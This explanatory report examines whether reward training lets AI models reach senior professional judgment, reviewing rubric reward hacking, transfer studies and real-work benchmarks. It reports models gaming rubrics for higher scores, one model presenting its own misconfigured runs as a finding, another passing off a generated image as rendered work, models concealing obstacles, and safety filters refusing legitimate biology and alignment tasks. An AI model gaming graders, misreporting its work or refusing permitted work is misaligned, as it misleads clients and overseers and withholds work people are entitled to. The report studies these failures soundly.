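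These values of a and b only illustrate the shape of the curve. Best-of-n would need roughly 200 billion answers to reach a d of 5. The largest experiment used 60,000 answers, for a d of about 3.2. Its results matched the formula's predictions, which were based on tests with up to 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(a − b × log d).

True quality probably falls because the grader makes errors that the model can learn to exploit. Random errors can't easily explain the fall, because Gao and colleagues showed that with simple, independent noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but would keep rising. Larger graders and more training comparisons helped, but graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

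Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons, M:

gain in quality ∝ √(the smaller of log M and d²)

When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a company that started with 1,000 would need about a trillion. The formula very closely fit the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It describes a ceiling in sense (b), where progress continues but gets extremely expensive. However, it assumes the company chooses which answers to compare before it knows anything about their quality. The formula doesn't rule out faster progress if the company trains a model, collects new comparisons between the model's improved answers, and then trains again.

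### Higher scores for worse work

Training on rubrics can produce the same rise and fall. In the medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best result on HealthBench, the physicians' test, after 200 steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Training a larger model with the weak grader didn't help. For models twice and more than four times the original size, the share of new credit that the judges rejected still rose by about 25 percentage points.

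*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a worse failure. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria physicians had written to judge whether an answer gets the main decision right. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text.

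Adding up points largely caused the loss, as with the law firm's Memo A. Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to see how the rubric scored the changes. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't help. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. Adding rules for what makes an answer fail brought the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. However, the untrained model's cautious answers also left out much of what the detailed rubrics required.

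In the same research, rubric training had better results in some areas outside medicine. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model's creative writing almost every time, and also preferred it in general conversation. On science questions, the two judges disagreed. The medical result may have been worse because one missed decision can ruin an otherwise good answer, which is also true of much legal and engineering work. All these judges were models, and the trained models were small.

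Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that as a model's total rubric score rose, some aspects of quality steadily declined because the model favored the aspects that many criteria covered. Training was more stable when they compared answers on each aspect separately. They also used overall preferences between answers to find aspects that the rubric had left out, which generally improved the answers.

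### Better graders

People who expect current training to succeed can reply that a company should pay for better graders, and the results with the strong medical grader support them. The obvious way to improve further is to have several models vote. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that this adds surprisingly little. He calculated how many independent judges a panel of k models is worth:

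effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When a panel of nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, the average correlation between two models' errors (r) was 0.39. The panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators' errors were much less correlated.

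Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that both were wrong in the same places. The more expensive versions had the same problem.

So the company needs a grader that is better without help, and for some work it won't have one. If the main problem with a memo is that the client should be worrying about a different contract, the grader has to notice this without being told. If the strongest available model can't, only a senior lawyer can provide the training signal, at a senior lawyer's hourly rate, and if no lawyer would notice the problem either, the signal can't come from opinions.

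### Graders that improve with the model

A model trained on a fixed rubric gets thousands of attempts to find the rubric's weaknesses, so another reply is to keep changing the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing random criteria at every training step. A company can also write new criteria during training, based on what the current model is doing wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to find and repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

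These methods can stop a model from exploiting a known kind of weakness, but somebody or something still has to recognize the mistake. A grader that is a copy of the model may miss it. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses models that train on their own most common answer. If a model starts by giving the same wrong answer 75% of the time and makes 32 attempts per round, there is at least a 98% chance this answer remains the most common after ten rounds. The analysis treats each question separately. In practice, learning from other questions can correct the mistake, so the result isn't a limit on self-training in general.

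Improving the grader along with the model works best when new information keeps arriving, such as partners' corrections or clients' complaints. It isn't possible when the grader and the model share a blind spot that no outside information exposes. Models tend to prefer their own output, which makes this situation more likely.

### Outcomes in place of opinions

The best way for a model to outperform the people it learns from is to learn from outcomes instead of their opinions. The chess program AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself, so it wasn't limited by anyone's opinion of a good move. As Zhang and colleagues note, it far surpassed the previous champion programs. Medical trials also let doctors learn from outcomes. A vote among doctors would have kept the compression stockings in use, but counting blood clots showed that they didn't work.

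Outcomes are much harder to use when there are few of them. By the usual statistical standards, it takes around 3,000 similar cases to show that a legal strategy that wins 55% of the time is better than one that wins 50%. An insurance company with tens of thousands of claims a year could train a model on outcomes, but a firm that handles forty lawsuits a year, all different, could not. When a case settles, nobody finds out what a jury would have decided.

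An outcome can also be a proxy reward. A model rewarded for the share of cases it wins might learn to advise clients to drop all but the easiest cases. Someone has to decide what counts as a good result for the client, and that is partly a matter of judgment.

All three replies are weakest when applied to choosing research problems, where outcomes arrive slowly and incompletely and even experienced researchers disagree. Averaging many researchers' opinions would remove many individual quirks but keep the prejudices the field shares. A model trained on those averages might well choose better than a typical researcher and still never pick a problem that the whole field has wrongly dismissed.

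## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgment elsewhere

No company can collect enough outcomes to train a model directly on choosing research problems. But it can give the model millions of attempts at mathematics and programming, where a check takes seconds, and hope that the skill carries over. Improvement on tasks the model did not train on is called transfer, and much of the case for a ceiling is that transfer is too weak. On this view, recent gains came mainly from verifiable rewards, most professional judgment offers no such reward, and practice on checkable tasks does little to improve that judgment.

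In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. He thinks writing does not meet these conditions. Writing may be a poor example, however, since judges who saw no rubric preferred a small model's creative writing after it was trained with rubrics.

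Kruer takes the strongest position against transfer. He accepts that companies can teach a model almost any specific task if levels of performance are clearly defined, but says models still fail or game the reward when a familiar task changes slightly. He points out that software firms keep hiring weak engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks. This suggests that benchmark skill doesn't fully transfer to the job, though firms may also want a person who can take responsibility for the code.

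### The disagreement in June 2026

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", and that the curve has not bent. These include "squishier" capabilities, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Anthropic also wrote that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce the judgment to choose which problems to work on. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic has no curve for choosing problems, only an early sign from a study of next steps in research sessions.

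The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord responded by asking for the evidence. He guessed that performance on tasks nobody can check follows a different curve, which levels off lower. He gave his reasons in a July 2026 interview, summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026). Training transformed mathematics and coding because a model could try a problem repeatedly, check the answer and reinforce whatever worked. A model learning to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones before it made a profit. The example assumes that the model learns only from outcomes, whereas café owners also learn in other ways. But Ord is right that there is little theory of how a model would become superhuman at a skill when its attempts can't be checked.

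Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that by May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Although nobody could have specified the method in advance, it was easy to check whether the jobs stopped crashing, whereas mistakes in legal advice may not become apparent for years.

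The evidence on code quality is the opinion of Anthropic's staff, many of whom think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Code quality is a better example of transfer, because a program can pass every test and still be hard to read. But both measures come from software, where models get an enormous amount of checkable practice, so they are weak evidence about law or medicine.

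Anthropic also notes that models used to fail at explaining jokes and inferring what other people think, and then became good at both. No program can check whether a joke has been explained well. However, Google's PaLM model could already explain jokes in 2022, before companies trained models on verifiable rewards at scale, so most of the improvement probably came from pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of more recent acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which are trained on verifiable rewards. It is still unclear whether this training helps with uncheckable work as much as pretraining did, and Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI.

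### Success in one try and in many

Before a skill can transfer, training has to produce one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use existing ones more often. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

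pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts at each problem (k) | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
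| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has quadrupled the score on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original model does better.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, the original version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers also read one original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success.

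*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model's default answer got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. Much of the gain from short training came from learning to format answers properly, although longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

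These results are less discouraging for professional work than they first appear, because a correct answer somewhere among 256 attempts is useful only if someone can find it. A programmer can run the tests on all 256, but a client who doesn't know the law can't pick out the one good memo. For her, nearly all the value lies in the first attempt, which is what reinforcement learning improves. Training does harm when it removes a rare approach that happened to be right. For example, if one in five of a model's memos used to mention a lapsing deadline and none do after training, generating more memos won't help.

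Making good steps more likely can also let a model complete tasks that were practically impossible for it. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps, and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 100 trillion attempts. If practice on the separate steps raises that rate to 90%, the model completes the proof about 12% of the time. Few people would say it could write the proof before the practice, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

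### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a much longer training run would overtake the original model. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu and others reported in 2025 that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks, can also take a model beyond its original abilities. Cheng and colleagues also cite Wen and others, who found that the comparison with the original model can change when graders mark the reasoning as well as the final answer.

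Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after training, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, training raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training raised the score with 1,024 attempts to 67%.

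Some of the losses are small. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83.3%, a loss of two problems. On the 2025 competition, also with 30 problems, it rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, a gain of two. The original model reached 100% on a multiple-choice science test, but random guessing would do the same with 1,024 attempts per question.

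When a model gets 1,024 attempts at each problem, its score depends mostly on problems that it solves about once in a thousand tries. If its success rate on a problem is one in 10,000, it has about a 10% chance of solving that problem in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to one in 500, the chance is 87%. The test then counts the problem as newly solved, although the model has only become more likely to do something it could already do. Cheng and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting can widen or narrow the range of solved problems. A change in that range therefore doesn't show whether the model can find new strategies.

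### What a fitted limit means

The upper limit, A, of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted applies to one starting model, one training recipe and one kind of problem, mathematics. They measured it on 1,000 problems held back from their training collection of about 53,000.

The team also replaced the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, and this, like the more precise arithmetic, raised the limit, A, by a large margin. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached that limit. Some recipes that looked better with little computing power ended up worse with a lot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, points out that a larger model in the same research matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. A company whose scores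 level off therefore has several things to try before concluding that the method is at fault.

Ord guesses that scores will level off at a lower limit on tasks outside the training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to scores on such tasks, and their results show how hard it would be to test this. They used the first 200 steps of training to predict the next 150. The predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. After training on mathematics and code together, the fitted limit on a programming test was 48.5% when they measured training in hours of computing and 38.0% when they measured the same run in steps. After training on mathematics alone, the fitted limit was 100%, and the curve's halfway point was far beyond any amount of training they had run.

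The limit also depended on what else the model was trained on. Adding the 5,000 programming problems raised the fitted limit on the 2024 mathematics competition from 36.1% to 46.6%. If a small amount of code can raise the limit on mathematics, then a plateau on legal advice in a model trained mainly on mathematics and code would be poor evidence that a model trained on a wider mixture would plateau at the same level.

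### What the gains cost

Even without a fixed limit, progress could become too expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much computing power further gains would take, using charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. Letting the model o1 use 100 times as much computing power while answering raised its score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's chart for the later model o3 showed a similar rise, from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

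Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was pretrained with about 100 times as much computing power as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that a model would need about 1,000 times as much computing power when answering to match the improvement from one such step. Reinforcement learning needed twice as many factors of ten as this, so Ord estimated that it would take 1,000,000 times as much computing power to match the same step.

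Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it was such a small part of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining for its model Grok 4 by July 2025. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

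Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing-power axis, and Ord had only a few points for estimating the slopes. Better algorithms can also change the slope a great deal. On comparable tests, Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older one. Doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten in Ord's estimates, so 10,000 becomes 100 and 1,000,000 becomes 1,000.

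Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. So a company may pay a great deal to reach a new level first, and much less to offer it two years later. Progress in mathematics continued after Ord thought the cheap gains were running out. Less than a year later, as Mukunda describes, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much of that progress came from more reinforcement learning and how much from better methods or longer reasoning.

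Ord's figures mostly come from competition mathematics, where every answer can be checked. The amount of training needed for a similar gain in judgment also depends on how much of what a model learns from checkable tasks carries over to judgment.

### Tests of transfer

Cheng and colleagues tested this directly by training two models on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained another copy of one of the models on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, while Gemma-3-12B-IT had already learned to follow instructions. The table gives their scores in percent.

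| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after mathematics | Qwen after mathematics and code | Gemma before | Gemma after mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
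| Health exam questions (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on checkable tasks clearly affects performance on other tasks. Qwen gained almost 12 points in planning from practising mathematics, and almost 18 when the practice included code. But it became worse at using tools and following instructions, and Gemma's scores on planning, science and tool use changed in the opposite direction to Qwen's. A developer couldn't have predicted these results from the mathematics scores.

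The comparison between the two models is not entirely fair. Gemma gained only 2.5 points on the mathematics competition, so it had little improvement to carry over. Qwen had never learned to answer questions in the expected form, and some of its gains probably come from learning that form. On a reading comprehension test, for example, its score rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after mathematics training, which is hard to explain by better reasoning alone.

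The health result is close to zero for both models, but it is weak evidence about medicine. Cheng and colleagues scored that test by the probability the model assigned to each answer, without letting it reason first, so better reasoning had little chance to help. Exam questions are also very different from deciding whether to call a doctor about a sick baby. They did not test legal advice or free writing.

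The researchers also trained Qwen to imitate written solutions to mathematics problems, which damaged its other skills far more than reinforcement learning did. Its competition score rose to 63.0%, well above the result from reinforcement learning, but its score for following instructions fell to 22.0% and its score for using tools fell to 4.1%. Commercial developers can limit such losses by mixing many kinds of task into the training.

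Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by how far two tasks call for the same strategies. In a simple version of their theory, with one training problem, a strategy's odds against another strategy on a new task change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (change in the odds on the training problem)^c

Here c measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. Suppose mathematics practice multiplies by nine the odds that a model works out an answer from the facts given rather than asking whether a fact is missing. If c is 0.5 for legal memos, the odds there triple. A model that was equally likely to do either will then answer from the facts given 75% of the time and ask 25% of the time. This helps if the client has supplied everything, but not if an important document is missing from the file.

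The numbers are invented, but the risk is real because competition problems normally contain every fact needed to solve them. A model trained on them therefore gets little credit for noticing that something is missing. Training on mathematics may make a model check its own legal work more carefully but do little for its judgment of when to stop and ask, or even make that judgment worse. A company could reduce this risk by including problems that can't be solved as stated and rewarding the model for saying so.

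### Weak transfer and no transfer

Weak transfer and no transfer have different consequences, though people who expect a ceiling sometimes treat them as the same. Cheng and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve to their results, in which the score rises by b points each time computing power is multiplied by e (about 2.7). On that curve, gaining ten points takes e^(10/b) times as much computing power.

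For Qwen's training on mathematics alone, b was 5.66 on the 2024 mathematics competition, 4.56 on planning and 1.28 on programming. Ten more points would therefore take about 6 times as much computing power in mathematics, 9 times in planning and 2,500 times in programming. No transfer would mean a b of zero, and no amount of computing power would help. (The last figure extends the curve far beyond the data, and the fit for programming was among the worst, so it is only an illustration.)

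A company that needed 2,500 times as much computing power would probably give up, and its customers would see the model stop improving, just as they would if no further improvement were possible. But the company could also train on programming directly. With the 5,000 programming problems added, b rose to 1.94, and gaining ten more points took about 170 times as much computing power instead of 2,500 times.

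The same choice exists for legal advice, where rubrics can replace automatic checks. If the rubrics and graders are good enough, weak transfer from mathematics hardly matters, because developers can train the model on legal advice directly. If they aren't, the obstacle is a ceiling in sense (c), and more training on mathematics would be an inefficient way to overcome it.

Transfer matters most for decisions that nobody can grade well even after the fact, such as which research problem deserves the next three years. A company has little to train on directly for these decisions, so it has to rely on skills the model learned from other tasks. Even a small positive b would support Anthropic's hope that research taste will improve along with everything else, though the training might cost more than anyone would pay. Measuring b would require many experienced researchers to grade the model's choices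 at several points during training, because they disagree too much about which problems are good for a few opinions to be enough.

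## How models perform on real professional work

Employers can test whether a model meets the senior standard by giving it real work and having experienced people grade the results, even if they don't know how it acquired its skills. Epoch AI ran two such tests in the autumn of 2026. They are the most relevant to this report's question because Epoch's staff held the models to the standard they apply to one another.

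### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its employees' regular work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no help from people. (The idea came from a smaller trial in February, in which Anson Ho tested models on three parts of his own job and all three attempts failed, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes.)

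Human graders checked the results against the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, meeting 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues would hand a task over to a model only if it met every criterion, and they report that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the criteria the models met may be mostly the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning one into an experiment somebody could run.

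In the second round, which Hong reported in November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. Still, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

A model that meets 82% of the criteria on long jobs is still likely to produce nothing acceptable, because acceptable work must meet every criterion. If a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all 20 on only about 2% of tasks.

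Standard benchmarks wouldn't have predicted the gap between the two leaders. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with it on the index, but the two models were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards" from Astra, which met 65% of Epoch's criteria. Both the claim and the score may be accurate, since a spreadsheet can look the way an industry expects while a research plan misses much of what one employer wants.

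The zero may understate what models can do. With only eleven tasks, a model that could do a fifth of such jobs would still fail all of them about 9% of the time. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task before the October test, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try and Epoch now partly automates that step. The score is therefore zero partly because Epoch removed work that models can already do.

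### The missing answers and the crowded chart

In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token budget (the maximum amount of text each model could produce) too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities.

The mistake could have badly distorted the results. Suppose a model answered correctly in 60% of all runs, and another 22% were blank because the program cut them off. With enough tokens, the model could have scored anywhere from 60% to 82%. A reader who thought the blanks meant the model couldn't do the tasks would assume 60%.

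A good researcher might also choose the wrong budget. But when more than a fifth of the answers are missing, a good researcher suspects the setup first, and can check it by rerunning a few of the blanks with a higher budget. Reporting the blanks as a finding was more serious than choosing the wrong budget, which a rerun can fix, because a false finding at the top of a report may mislead readers, especially those who never see the raw data.

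In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It put so much information into the chart that the main message was hard to see, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple chart. The discarded task shows that Fable 5.1 could draw a chart. It was much worse at deciding what to leave out, and it evidently didn't learn that from the examples.

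Rubric training may have contributed to the clutter in Fable 5.1's charts. The rubrics in the Scale AI experiment mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became less concise. A rubric like that gives a designer no credit for leaving out unnecessary labels. Epoch's test can't show whether rubric training had this effect on Fable 5.1, which might also clutter its charts because it is bad at seeing how a finished image looks to a reader.

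### Recognizing good work

The models in the November test had trouble identifying the key findings of their own research. They also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Ranking findings is a large part of the job, because a report with only true results can still fail if it places the one that should change the reader's mind below less important ones.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This could explain some of the other weaknesses, because a model that rates its first draft above an expert's is less likely to revise it. It also matters for reliability, because a model that can't tell its weak work from an expert's good work can't flag its own failures. As with the associate who flagged none of his bad memos, somebody has to check everything it does.

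The team that runs the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, also found that models tend to overestimate the quality of their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The team added a second model as a critic, which opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief. The first model keeps revising until the work passes the critic's review or the budget runs out. This improved the results, so a company can fix part of the problem without new training by changing how it organizes the models.

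OpenAI reports a related fault in two of its own tests, where the GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's programming tool, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models can often detect an obstacle but don't report it. A problem that the model hasn't detected, like the low token budget, would be much harder to fix with an instruction.

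### Other tests of real work

Several other tests use professional work, and their best scores run from 15% to 74%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them: GDPval from OpenAI, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, and the Remote Labor Index. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives its latest scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can do open-ended machine-learning research. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October. The FrontierCode 2.0 score used here is from a comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

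| Test | Work | Grading | Best score | Date of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, about 7 hours each | Experts compare the output with a professional's | 74% as good or better (GPT-5.2 Pro) | February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, about 2 hours each | A model applies a rubric | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | February 2026 |
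| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects, about 29 hours each | People compare the output with the freelancer's | 15.8% as good or better (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 |
| InnovationEval | Inventing a technique for training models | Gain in performance, compared with a human paper's | 15% of the human gain | October 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | Whether a project's maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | November 2026 |
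| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance | Pass or fail by default in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | November 2026 |

GPT-5.2 Pro's high score on GDPval is less impressive than it looks, because the expert graders only say which of two pieces of work they prefer or rate the two as equal. A grader can prefer the model's report and still want to rewrite it, and a loss counts the same whether the report was slightly less tidy or quoted a client the wrong price. Brand and Burnham also note that outsiders know little about whether the graders judge the work as paying customers would or react to appearances. GPT-5.2 Pro is now several generations old, and current models would probably score higher.

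The tasks are also unusually well defined. GDPval's prompt and attached files contain everything the model needs to know, apart from what it can look up on the web. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a customer's request and a price list. In a real office, she might also have to check whether the customer had paid for the last order. APEX-Agents is more realistic because it hides the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' files. But someone has still defined every task in advance, and the model can't ask questions. Brand and Burnham conclude that models that score highly on these tests would shift professionals' time toward planning, delegating and checking, but that the scores wouldn't show that a model could do the whole job.

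The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic work, because clients paid freelancers to do it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values the 240 projects at $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, which means its work matched or beat the freelancer's on about 38 projects. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. When the index began, less than a year earlier, the best score was 2.5%.

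Much of the work is visual, however, so the index tests professional judgment less directly than Epoch's tasks do. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. A model may be able to recognize a good ring but unable to make one with the software. The models had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 applications, but they had to work on Linux, and Brand and Burnham point out that popular design programs such as Photoshop don't run on it.

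GPT-5.5 failed in a more worrying way on an architecture project. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model with no surface textures and a good-looking picture made with an image generator rather than from the model, so a client who looked only at the picture would have approved the work.

An automated judge can make the same mistake. The index's team built one from a leading model and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. They then tested it on two newer models.

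| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge had accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, about two thirds of its approvals would still have been wrong. The Center for AI Safety says that a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them as a client would, which models are still bad at. This is a small example of a ceiling in sense (c), because the model grading the work has the same weakness as the model doing it. But the judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for training if it also ranks different attempts at the same project correctly, which the team did not test.

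FrontierCode 2.0's standard is close to the senior one, because a maintainer who merges a change has to live with it. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in Anthropic's own comparison. This is a strong result by that standard, and it means about half the changes were good enough. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June on the hardest part of the earlier FrontierCode, but the tests differ too much for the two scores to measure progress.

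Software is also the field where models get the most practice on tasks with checkable results. Much worse performance in other fields would support the argument about weak transfer. The best score on GDPx was 12% when it came out on November 1 and is still only 19.3%, but SemiAnalysis made the test very difficult on purpose, partly so that it would still separate models released in later years. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how models do on ordinary work in the same field.

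Safety filters also lower the GDPx scores. Some models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a refusal counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues think it is defensible to rank models with or without those fields. A filter that blocks legitimate work makes a model less useful to a biologist, but a refusal doesn't show how good the model's judgment in biology is.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% on GDPx, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 16.4%, but it was far behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. The two tests may measure different mixtures of skills, since the better model should win on both if professional judgment were a single ability. That would fit Kahneman and Klein's view that human expertise is also uneven.

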